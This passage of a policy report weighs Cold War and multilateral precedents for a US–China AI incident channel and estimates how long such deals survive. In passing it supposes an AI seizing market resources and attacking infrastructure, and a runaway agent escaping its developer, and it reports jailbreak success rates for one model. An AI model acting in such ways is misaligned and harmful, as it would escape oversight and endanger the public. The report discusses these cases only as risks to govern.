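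Studies of international organisations have found a similar pattern. Since 1815, about 28 per cent of those with global membership have died, against 41 per cent of regional ones. A large membership may help an organisation survive, but successful organisations also attract members. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, analysed the survival of 150 organisations and found that the size of the secretariat was the only significant predictor of death; organisations with larger staffs were less likely to die. A broad membership may therefore help mainly by paying for permanent staff, who have reasons to keep the organisation alive. Neither the hotline nor INCSEA has a secretariat, and nobody has announced one for the AI incident channel.

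States also choose how many partners to have, so any simple comparison of bilateral and multilateral agreements is suspect. Fordham and Poast (2016), in *All Alliances Are Multilateral*, argue that any alliance could have had three or more members, so researchers need to explain why the founders of a bilateral one kept others out. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* reports that unreliable allies more often end up in multilateral alliances, which dilute the risk those allies pose. If multilateral alliances proved less durable, the reason might be their unreliable members rather than the number of members.

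An agreement's age could matter as well, but the evidence conflicts. *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* (Bennett, 1997) covers 207 alliances, which appeared more likely to dissolve the longer they lasted. International organisations, by contrast, seem most vulnerable in their first three decades. A forecast that assumes a constant exit rate could therefore overstate the long-term survival of an alliance-like deal and understate that of an established institution.

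### Three pairs of similar agreements

Comparing agreements on the same subject removes some of the confounding. The rules of the multilateral Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea closely resemble INCSEA's. Twenty-one Pacific navies, including those of the United States, China and Russia, adopted the code in Qingdao in April 2014.

No navy has formally renounced the code, but its rules are voluntary, so a navy would gain little by leaving. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea.

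The *Decatur* encounter happened under both a multilateral code and a bilateral one. The United States and China had already put rules similar to the multilateral code's into their own memorandum of November 2014, and their officers could discuss incidents at the MMCA meetings. The two countries' dispute over who may sail where explains the encounter better than the number of parties to either agreement or the multilateral code's lack of an annual review like INCSEA's.

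The INF and CFE treaties are the closest match among agreements that cut forces. Both came from the period between 1988 and 1998, which many arms control specialists remember as a "golden era," according to Edelman's *Arms Control* (2021). NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed the CFE Treaty in November 1990, and it led to the destruction of tens of thousands of heavy weapons.

The United States left the INF Treaty 31 years after it took effect, and Russia left the CFE Treaty in November 2023, also after 31 years. Russia had already suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007. NATO members did not stop sharing treaty data with Russia in response until 2011, whereas the United States responded to Russia's suspension of New START within months. After Russia withdrew from the CFE Treaty, NATO members suspended their own participation. The treaty still exists in law but no longer serves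 the purpose for which the two blocs created it.

Monitoring offers a third comparison. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in January 2002 and eventually had 34 parties, members flew unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory. New START inspections stopped after nine years, while the United States remained in Open Skies for almost nineteen years and Russia for almost twenty.

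Open Skies looks more durable on those figures, but the comparison changes if successive bilateral treaties are counted together. Washington and Moscow replaced their agreements as they expired, and their inspectors worked under the INF Treaty, then START I, then New START from 1988 to 2020, with one short break between treaties. Open Skies, by contrast, needed cooperation from states that had separate disputes with one another. A dispute between Russia and Georgia prevented the members from agreeing on flight quotas for 2018, and the regular flights did not take place that year.

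The Open Skies Treaty stayed in force after its largest members left. The United States withdrew in November 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights. Russia then asked the remaining NATO members to guarantee that they would not pass images to Washington, and withdrew in December 2021 when it did not get the assurances it wanted. More than thirty states still belong. They can still conduct observation flights over one another, but the treaty no longer lets Americans fly over Russia or Russians over the United States.

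These pairs are too few and too imperfect to estimate how the number of parties affects how long an agreement lasts. Russia's worsening relations with the West damaged both bilateral and multilateral agreements, and the multilateral ones included the same rivals. In all three pairs, adding members did not protect the part of the arrangement that depended on those rivals.

### Treaties that two or three powers began

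The division between bilateral and multilateral agreements also fails to describe how governments negotiated them. Scoville (1977) recounts that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty in the summer of 1963, and that more than 100 states later subscribed to it. Any amendment requires the approval of all three founders, so a treaty with about 125 members still depends on agreement among those three.

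The Non-Proliferation Treaty began in a similar way, with the United States and the Soviet Union presenting identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967. Other governments then won changes, including a promise to negotiate on disarmament and an initial term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. The members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. The wider negotiations thus gave states without nuclear weapons some influence, though the central division between nuclear and non-nuclear states remained.

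Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968, and in 1971 the two superpowers presented identical drafts of what became the Biological Weapons Convention. The British version would have let the UN secretary-general investigate alleged use, but the superpowers' version sent complaints to the Security Council, where each had a veto. The weak arrangements that later helped the Soviet Union cheat therefore came from a bargain between two governments, not from the difficulty of getting many to agree.

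The superpowers also shaped the Seabed Treaty, which Barry (1972) calls "a superpower symbiosis" in the subtitle of *The Seabed Arms Control Issue 1967-1971*. They played a similar role in the Outer Space Treaty and the Environmental Modification Convention. Six of the ten broad weapons conventions therefore rest at least partly on texts that Washington and Moscow drafted.

Classifying these six treaties as superpower agreements would lower the annual withdrawal rate from 1.6 to 0.6 per cent and raise ten-year survival from 85 to 94 per cent, without any change in the treaties themselves. Both powers have belonged to the six for a total of about 330 agreement-years without leaving, and reclassification would add those years to the 190 for the superpowers' own arms limits.

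Broad conventions have also lost fewer members when the superpowers helped draft them. Six of the seven exits were from the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which smaller states created without the great powers. The other, by North Korea, was from one of the six conventions for which the superpowers wrote drafts. Great-power support might help a treaty keep its members, although the other six exits were all part of one recent episode and the superpowers mostly drafted bans they could tolerate.

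Opening a bilateral agreement to other countries does not always work. In 2007 the United States and Russia invited all states to join them in giving up the missiles that the INF Treaty banned, but no other country did. China already had many such missiles, and the United States later cited them as one of its reasons for leaving the treaty. A US–China limit on AI could run into the same problem if other countries became serious competitors but stayed outside it.

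### What the number of parties does change

For a forecaster, the important number is how many members an agreement cannot do without. If each essential party leaves independently at the same annual rate, an agreement survives t years with probability

exp(−number of essential parties × exit rate × t).

If each country has a 1 per cent chance of leaving each year, a deal that needs only the United States and China has an 82 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If the deal also needs Russia, the chance falls to 74 per cent. Adding a hundred states whose departure would not end the US–China deal leaves its chance at 82 per cent, unless their presence changes how the United States or China behaves.

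Having more parties might make an agreement last longer, because a country that left would annoy more governments. If that prospect cut each essential party's annual exit rate from 1 to 0.7 per cent, the agreement's chance of surviving ten years would rise from 82 to 87 per cent. The size of that reduction is invented, and no study cited here measures the real one. Schmidt's penalty shows that other states react to an exit, but not how often the prospect of that reaction has stopped a great power from leaving.

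More members could also make the agreement harder to update. This matters more for AI than for landmines, since officials may need to revise technical thresholds every year or two. The US and China could keep the thresholds in a bilateral annex and let other countries join only the general promises. Those countries would then have some stake in the promises, but the annex would still depend on both the US and China taking part.

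## Which precedents have been proposed for a US–China AI deal, and how well do they fit?

Most proposals for a US–China AI deal are modeled on agreements between Washington and Moscow. The Chinese government and the United Nations have instead created bodies for many countries, and other analysts want the United States and China to exchange information without making commitments. They disagree partly about what a deal should do. A hotline for warnings, a limit on AI training and a worldwide convention would require different things of the two governments, so no single precedent is likely to fit all three.

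### Borrowing from the Cold War

About three weeks after the Geneva talks of May 2024, Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed copying the 1963 hotline and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, imagines an autonomous American military system that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Washington would want Beijing to know that the system's actions were unintended. In another example, an AI from a third country starts accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to break into critical infrastructure, and the two governments have only minutes to act together.

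The line could be new or use existing hotlines. An accompanying agreement would cover AI accidents and could also require notice of major training runs and new military AI systems, much as the 1971 agreement requires notice of some missile launches. These measures would not affect export controls on chips. Ruhl notes that experts in both countries have supported similar measures.

The September 2026 understanding includes the line but, as far as the published texts show, none of the duties to notify. Notice of training runs also depends on what companies tell their own governments. In 2024 Ruhl could point to an American executive order that required companies to report such runs, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. A June 2026 order set up a framework for companies to work with the government on their models' risks, but the framework may not give officials the same information.

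For AI in weapons, the usual model is INCSEA. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for ships and aircraft. Outsiders can't inspect the software that controls an autonomous vessel, so they could hardly check a ban on certain kinds of programming. They can see how the vessel behaves, so rules about behaviour, such as not firing first, would be easier to police. Governments could also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, mark their systems to show how autonomous they are, and keep them out of some places.

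Horowitz and Scharre also describe how such rules can fail. Captains had to act largely on their own at sea, and for centuries European prize law governed which ships they could attack and how they had to treat the crews. The law broke down in the First World War because submarines had to surface to follow it, which exposed them to attack. Rules for autonomous weapons could break down in the same way if following them became a disadvantage in battle.

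The idea has had some support in both countries. Ruhl reports that the US National Security Commission on AI suggested such an agreement, and Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, cited INCSEA in February 2020 when arguing for confidence-building measures that would include military AI. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) developed the proposal for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific. Washington and Beijing are not known to have negotiated one. Horowitz and Scharre concede that US and Chinese ships and aircraft kept having incidents despite the agreements of 1998 and 2014, so new rules for machines might do no better.

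In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy propose a standing forum based on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), an existing agreement between the United States and China. Officials would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other and review incidents afterwards. Subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives. Godek and Elmgren argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

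This argument has limits, since China cancelled the MMCA talks in 2022 over a dispute about Taiwan. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh propose housing an AI channel in civilian agencies because they think military ones are more vulnerable to political shocks. The State Department could lead for the United States, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models from the leading companies. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, its main AI regulator.

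INCSEA's history suggests the opposite, since David Winkler attributes the agreement's survival partly to the naval officers who ran it. But the Soviet navy had its own reasons to protect INCSEA, and it isn't clear which Chinese agency, civilian or military, would have similar reasons to protect an AI channel.

Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, cite a less familiar Cold War precedent, in which American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about technology for preventing the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They want similar exchanges about how to test AI models, including how to organize teams that try to defeat a model's safeguards. Each country would keep its methods of attack secret.

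RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) finds that sharing nuclear safety technology with Moscow worked partly because the two sides had dealt with each other before. With China and Pakistan, the lack of earlier engagement hindered sharing, even though circumstances tended to favour it. RAND also warns that AI safety technology often has other uses. Unlike a lock on a warhead, which doesn't make the warhead more powerful, a method for making a model follow instructions reliably can make the model more useful to an army.

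A bilateral limit on AI itself has fewer advocates. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) urged Trump to strike an "AI deal" with China because unchecked escalation by either country could undermine global security. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The best argument for such limits is that neither government will slow down alone if it expects the other to keep going. A mutual limit would remove that reason to race, and with verification neither government would have to trust the other to comply.

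Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* argues that rivals probably can't cooperate on one subject in isolation from the rest of their relationship. It says AI will require increasingly detailed coordination, supported by deep economic, cultural and scientific contact that would let each country see informally what the other was doing. Communication agreements between Washington and Moscow survived long periods of hostility, but the treaties that limited their forces did not. Nonzero's objection is therefore much stronger against an agreement to limit AI than against a hotline for warnings.

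### Opening the deal to other countries

Supporters of a broad body argue that everyone exposed to AI's risks should have a say in managing them. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. At the event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A practical argument for wide membership is that people in any country can misuse a model, so rules that bind only the United States and China would leave most of the world uncovered.

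WAICO is gaining members but is not yet operating. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more soon joined, but that the organization was still settling its leadership and governance. At a November briefing, China's foreign ministry said that Beijing had ratified the agreement and that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

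The ministry said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and on building capacity in the Global South. These accounts contain no mention of limits on what members may build, or of the United States as a member. Xiao notes that some in Washington see WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

The United Nations has a wider membership but has also avoided binding rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel publishes annual reports on AI's risks and opportunities but does not prescribe policy. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States voted against.

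The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, published a far more demanding draft agreement in November 2025. It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt work towards superintelligence until it can proceed safely. Members would cap the computing power used in training and ban the most dangerous research. They would also track advanced AI chips and check how they are used, because members would not trust each other to comply. The institute's researchers acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will for it, and no government is known to have adopted the draft.

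This draft combines the bilateral and multilateral models. Other countries would join, but the agreement would depend on a bargain between the United States and China, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty depended on one between the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Talking without promising anything

In *AI Dialogue with China*, published a week before Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing, R Street, a think tank that generally favours free markets, welcomes talks but opposes any formal limit on AI. It cites two treaties as warnings. When Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934, the other members had already planned their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly violated it.

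R Street considers AI vulnerable to both dangers. Outsiders could not tell whether a research programme was following the rules, and AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage that inspectors could measure. A country that complied could therefore fall behind.

Biological weapons are a weaker precedent than they seem. Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, so the treaty did not take away a weapon the United States still wanted. Supporters of AI limits can propose advanced chips as an equivalent to warship tonnage, since inspectors could count them. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so capabilities would soon grow even under a limit on computing power.

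Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, emphasize how much power AI could give a state. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, objects on more practical grounds. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he said at a Brookings Institution event in October that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

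MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe an exchange without formal commitments. Government experts would meet regularly to compare how they test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how they reduce those risks. Neither side would offer concessions in return for the other's restraint. The talks would exclude export controls, policy on open models and Chinese access to American models.

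One proposed precedent is the 2024 Lima statement, in which the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither president made this policy conditional on the other's agreement. Both sides already wanted it, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did. Talks between them would help both improve their methods and show each whether the other had thought seriously about a danger. Sheehan warns that without this information, leaders on each side will assume the other is ignoring safety to win. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that his approach may not be enough.

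Knight and Singer give an example of rules converging without a bilateral treaty. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China outlawed unauthorized editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee. This was a fairly easy case because China gave up little of strategic value. Leaders who thought a dangerous AI project could give them a decisive advantage would have much more reason to resist restrictions on it.

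The exchange model is close to the most modest proposals based on the Cold War. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that each side might commit to contacting the other if something urgent happened between meetings, which is roughly the purpose of the AI incident channel. The larger disagreement is over whether such contact should eventually lead to limits.

Several Chinese scholars also prefer narrow steps. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected their views around the time of the May summit. Xiao considered a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggested exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises. In September she proposed that the governments first name emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, a step that could later develop into a fuller crisis mechanism.

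Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also wants a limited agenda, partly so that neither country can use AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open models or scientific exchange. She says China would not accept a passive role in a system whose rules the United States alone had set. Yet she opposes a "closed club" of technological powers and wants the Global South included.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposes extending the Lima statement to Britain, France and Russia, then taking it to the United Nations, while the United States and China work out its details. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with two powers.

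### How well do the precedents fit AI?

These proposals rest on different assumptions about AI. Six features help to show which past agreements are the best comparison.

Whether a bilateral deal fits depends partly on how many actors can cause the harm. Elmgren and Koh favour a bilateral channel because the United States and China lead in advanced AI, and because more parties would bring competing agendas. The same reasoning supports a bilateral limit on the largest training runs, as long as few other countries can match them. However, a paper from Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre where Xiao works, warns that small groups or even individuals could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. Preventing misuse therefore favours a broad convention. A warning line still suits two parties, because its main purpose is to stop either government from mistaking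 an accident or a criminal's attack for an attack by the other.

The US and Soviet governments owned the warships and missiles that their agreements covered, but companies develop most advanced AI. Shaw, Herzog and Potter write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the US and China, where companies and universities have much of the knowledge while governments have the power to act.

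Governments can still control these companies when they choose to. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted foreign access to the model, and the company withdrew it from public use. The government later lifted the restrictions. China already requires companies to register and test models, according to Sheehan. Among broad treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention is especially relevant to privately owned AI companies because it lets inspectors into private chemical plants. A bilateral deal could copy those inspections without needing the convention's broad membership.

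A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Almost all of China's models are open in this way. Knight and Singer report that one of them, DeepSeek's R1-0528, gave harmful responses 94 per cent of the time when tested with standard methods of defeating safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for similar American systems.

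The INF Treaty is a poor precedent for published models, because its inspectors could watch each side destroy a known number of missiles, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights after people have downloaded them. The spread of open models favours a broad convention over a bilateral one, since people in every country can have copies. But even a broad convention could only regulate how people use those copies and what developers release next.

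The INCSEA model suits rules about how drones behave, because each side's forces can watch the other's drones and see a breach. A duty to report AI incidents is harder to check, since a government could keep quiet about an incident that never left a company's computers. The 1971 accidents agreement has a similar weakness.

Limits on training would require much more intrusive checks. According to the magazine article *MAD problem*, even an agreement on common safety tests could require inspections. Alternatively, the two countries could send information about data-centre activity to an international umpire, like the UN agency that monitors nuclear material. The INF Treaty and START I would be reasonable precedents if inspectors could verify how the largest data centres were being used. Otherwise, the Biological Weapons Convention would be a better one, even though it has many more parties.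 Inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build them, but checking what a company has trained might expose its trade secrets.

**Are the two sides' stakes symmetrical?** Elmgren and Koh fear that China could demand concessions for joining a communication channel. They think the best safeguard is for both sides to see the risks similarly, and they find some signs of this. Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model, which had found unknown weaknesses in software, seems to have made the Trump administration more concerned about advanced AI. Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control", and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Shared fears of this kind strengthen the case for the communication agreements between Washington and Moscow as a precedent.

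A limit on AI would affect the United States and China less equally than arms limits affected the superpowers. Chinese developers have far less computing power because of American export controls, so a high cap on computing power might bind only American companies, while a ban on publishing model weights would mostly hurt Chinese companies. The superpowers faced this problem too, and negotiated over different mixes of missiles and bombers, though they could at least count the weapons they were trading off. Arms-limiting agreements therefore remain the closest precedent.

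Rapid change in AI favours communication agreements, whose parties can discuss new risks without amending the text. Technical limits would need frequent updates, which favours a bilateral deal over a broad one. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to China Daily. The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) took about four years from the first American proposal to signature, and a limit on AI that took as long to negotiate could be obsolete before it took effect. Ruhl argues that even a modest agreement should not depend on what current models can do, because those details soon become irrelevant.

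### What this means for three possible deals

The table compares each kind of deal with its closest class of precedents. A "poor" fit means the precedents involved a substantially different problem, so their record is a less reliable guide.

| Feature | A: incident channel and dialogue, compared with communication agreements | B: verified bilateral limit, compared with arms-limiting agreements | C: broad AI convention, compared with weapons conventions |
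|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Good: two governments could misread an incident | Fair: other countries could catch up | Good: many people could misuse the technology |
| Private firms | Poor: governments depend on companies for information | Poor: the superpowers limited weapons they owned | Fair: one convention inspects private plants |
| Open weights | Fair: a warning could still help after a release | Poor: inspectors cannot count or destroy every copy | Fair: biological knowledge also spreads |
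| Visible breaches | Fair: governments could also hide some nuclear accidents | Uncertain: depends on monitoring data centres | Fair: some conventions also lack reliable checks |
| Symmetrical stakes | Good for shared threats, poor for secret programmes | Poor: a single limit could bind one side much more | Uncertain: depends on the rules |
| Speed of change | Good: officials can change the agenda | Poor: technical limits would age quickly | Poor: many states would have to agree on updates |

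**Deal A**, an incident channel with a dialogue, most resembles the communication and conduct agreements between Washington and Moscow. It limits nothing, requires little of either government and helps most when both fear the same event. The Washington–Moscow agreements are a good guide to whether the US and China would formally abandon the channel. The US–China agreements are a better guide to whether Beijing would answer a call during a crisis, because Beijing has a poor record of answering Washington's calls.

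Routine use could make the channel more dependable. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for a "habit of talking" before an emergency. Elmgren and Koh also want regular exchanges between emergencies, but would exclude clearly hostile acts by either government from the channel, which would limit it to subjects on which both sides want each other's help. But officials may not know who is responsible when an incident begins, so they might hesitate to use the channel just when it could prevent a mistake.

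**Deal B**, a verified bilateral limit on AI development, most resembles the arms-limiting agreements between Washington and Moscow, which also required two rivals to give up something valuable. An AI limit would probably be harder to make work. Washington and Moscow could count missiles that they owned and that took years to build, whereas an AI limit would have to cover private companies and a technology that changes within months. Washington and Beijing have also never made a bilateral arms limitation agreement with inspections.

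**Deal C**, a broad AI convention that both countries join, could have different precedents depending on its purpose. Rules against using AI to make weapons would be close to the Biological Weapons Convention, or to the Chemical Weapons Convention if inspectors could visit companies. An organization like WAICO that mainly offers training and cooperation would be closer to UNESCO. The United States has never left a broad weapons convention it joined, but it has left UNESCO more than once, so a forecaster who judged every broad AI agreement by the weapons conventions would be too confident that the United States would stay. Getting both countries to join is a separate obstacle, since the United States has opposed the UN panel and appears to be absent from WAICO.

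None of these precedents fits an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. When Lyndon Johnson used the hotline in 1967 to explain why American forces were rushing to the USS *Liberty*, he knew what they were doing and could give them orders. A president who warned Beijing about a runaway AI agent might not know where it was running or how to stop it. The warning could still prevent retaliation, but the two countries would also need technical help from each other and from the companies involved.

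The closest match for that case may be the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a state to notify others when an accident, including one at a civilian reactor, releases radioactive material that could affect them. It has many members, including the United States and China, but mainly requires them to communicate, so a forecaster who considered only bilateral superpower agreements and weapons conventions would miss it. An important weakness of this precedent is that foreign monitoring stations can detect radiation that a government has failed to report, but they have no comparable way to detect an escaped AI.

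## What base rate does each choice of precedent give?

A forecaster can assign an exit rate to each of the three possible deals: an incident channel with a dialogue (Deal A), a verified bilateral limit on AI development (Deal B) and a broad convention (Deal C). The survival figures below are this report's own calculations from the exit counts already given.

Three of the four classes of precedent have no exits, so the rule of three gives only a deliberately pessimistic floor on survival. A forecaster also needs a middle estimate. One simple choice is the exit rate that would give a 50 per cent chance of seeing no exits. Over N agreement-years, that rate satisfies exp(−rate × N) = 0.5, so it is about 0.69/N. For the 378 agreement-years of communication agreements between Washington and Moscow, it is 0.18 per cent a year.

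The arms-limiting class had four withdrawals or suspensions in 177 agreement-years, so its middle estimate is the observed rate of 2.3 per cent a year. Its floor is calculated with 9.2, the equivalent figure for four exits, instead of the 3 in the rule of three. Each cell of the table gives the middle estimate, with the floor in brackets.

| | Communication and conduct (Washington–Moscow) | Arms-limiting (Washington–Moscow) | Multilateral (US or China leaves a weapons convention they share) | US–China |
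|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest kind of deal | A | B | C | A |
| Record | 0 exits in 378 years | 4 exits in 177 years | 0 exits in 201 years | 0 exits in about 100 years |
| One year | 99.8% (99%) | 98% (95%) | 99.7% (99%) | 99% (97%) |
| Five years | 99% (96%) | 89% (77%) | 98% (93%) | 97% (86%) |
| Ten years | 98% (92%) | 80% (60%) | 97% (86%) | 93% (74%) |
| Five years, if all agreements in the class stand or fall together | 95% (79%) | – | 92% (70%) | 89% (60%) |
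| Ten years, on the same assumption | 90% (62%) | – | 85% (49%) | 79% (36%) |

The last two rows are the safer basis for a forecast about two rivals, because a single rupture could end all their agreements at once. These rows use the calendar years over which each class has existed (63, 42 and 29) instead of total agreement-years. Arms-limiting agreements have no entry there because some ended while others continued, which contradicts the assumption that they end together.

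For Deal C, the survival figures apply only after both countries have joined. The United States and China both belong to six of the ten weapons conventions counted earlier. If the chance of both joining a new AI convention were also 60 per cent, the chance that both would be bound by it five years later would be about 55 per cent (60 per cent × 92 per cent). This estimate is generous, because China joined most of the conventions years after they took effect. Donald Trump also told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

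### Would the AI incident channel work in a crisis in 2031?

A useful forecast for the AI incident channel has to cover whether the two governments will finish building it, whether it will last five years, and whether the other side will answer during an incident.

Eight of the ten communication agreements that Washington and Moscow signed took effect, as did all five of the US–China military and leaders' agreements. Together, that is 13 out of 15, or 87 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 64 to 98 per cent.

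The estimate of the channel's legal survival gives equal weight to the communication agreements between Washington and Moscow, which match its content, and the US–China agreements, which match its parties. Using the cautious rows of the table, the five-year survival rate is 92 per cent. It would be 69 per cent if both floors applied, and 98 per cent if the agreements in each class were independent.

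The record in crises is much worse, and US–China channels worked promptly in only one of five, counting General Mark Milley's call in October 2020. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a rate of (1 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 29 per cent. The count is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 1 and 66 per cent.

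| Step | Middle estimate | Range | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The channel starts operating | 87% | 64–98% | 87% |
| It survives legally for five years | 92% | 69–98% | 79% |
| The other side answers promptly in a serious political crisis | 29% | 1–66% | 23% |

There is therefore about a 79 per cent chance that the channel will legally exist in five years, and about a 23 per cent chance that it will exist and Beijing would promptly answer a call from Washington in a serious crisis. Multiplying the low ends of all the ranges gives less than 1 per cent, and multiplying the high ends gives 63 per cent. Both extremes are unlikely, because the probability of every step would have to be at the same end of its range.

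Leaving out the Milley call lowers the chance of an answer from 29 to 17 per cent and the final product from 23 to 13 per cent. The lower figures are better for a crisis like those of 2001 or 2023, when Beijing was angry and Washington wanted to talk.

Neither figure applies to an AI incident during a calm period, and there is no earlier case to count. If a runaway agent threatened both countries while relations were good, each would want the other's help, so the chance of an answer would probably be well above 29 per cent.

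The 79 per cent figure for legal existence may be too high because it is calculated as if the channel were a formal agreement, whereas Kelly and colleagues described the September summit as ending without one. If the two informal working groups between Washington and Moscow are also counted, only eight of twelve communication arrangements, or 67 per cent, lasted at least five years.

### How likely is such a crisis?

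The channel is more likely than not to face a serious crisis within five years. There have been five since 1998, or about one every six years, counting the scare of October 2020. If crises occur at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in any five-year period is 58 per cent, or 50 per cent if the 2020 scare is excluded.

A published forecast of a narrower event offers a check on this method. In September 2022, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked a team of its most accurate forecasters how likely it was that an air or sea incident between American and Chinese forces would cause military casualties before 2028. Their median answer was 19 per cent (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, 2022). Among the crises counted here, only the 2001 collision would qualify. One such event between January 1998 and September 2022 implies the same 19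 per cent chance over the forecast period of five years and four months.

The exact match is partly luck, because starting the count in 1979, when the two countries established diplomatic relations, would give about 11 per cent. The forecasters also considered two factors that a simple count leaves out: increased activity in the South China Sea, which raised the risk, and the use of drones, which lowered it because shooting one down causes no deaths.

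### How long would a limit on AI development last?

The closest precedent for a bilateral limit is the class of arms-limiting agreements, excluding the two nuclear testing treaties because they restrict little in practice. These agreements had four withdrawals or suspensions in about 105 agreement-years, or 3.8 per cent a year. At that rate, an agreement has an 83 per cent chance of surviving five years and a 68 per cent chance of surviving ten. Because the estimate is based on only four exits, the five-year figure could be as low as 65 per cent or as high as 94 per cent.

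A signed limit would also have to come into force, as nine of the eleven arms-limiting agreements between Washington and Moscow did (82 per cent). A signed limit on AI would therefore have about a 68 per cent chance of taking effect and then lasting five years (82 per cent × 83 per cent).

The largest discount comes before signing, because the United States and China are not negotiating such a limit. In June 2026, Metaculus users gave a 9 per cent chance that the two countries would reach an agreement before 2029 to limit frontier AI development (Metaculus). Multiplying this by 68 per cent gives about a 6 per cent chance that the two governments sign a limit before 2029 and that it then takes effect and lasts five years.

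That figure would be too high for the most demanding proposals, such as the halt in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). SALT I and New START capped weapons that both sides continued to own and modernize. A halt would restrict governments much more, so they would have a stronger reason to leave it.

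### Mixing the classes

A forecaster who is unsure which class applies can give each one a weight that reflects how well it fits, then average:

survival = w₁ × S₁ + w₂ × S₂ + w₃ × S₃ + w₄ × S₄

Each S is a class's survival rate over the chosen period, and the weights add up to 1. The next table applies three sets of weights to the legal survival of the AI incident channel once it is operating. It uses the cautious rows for the three classes that have them.

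| Weights | Communication and conduct | Arms-limiting | Multilateral | US–China | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly by content | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 93% | 87% |
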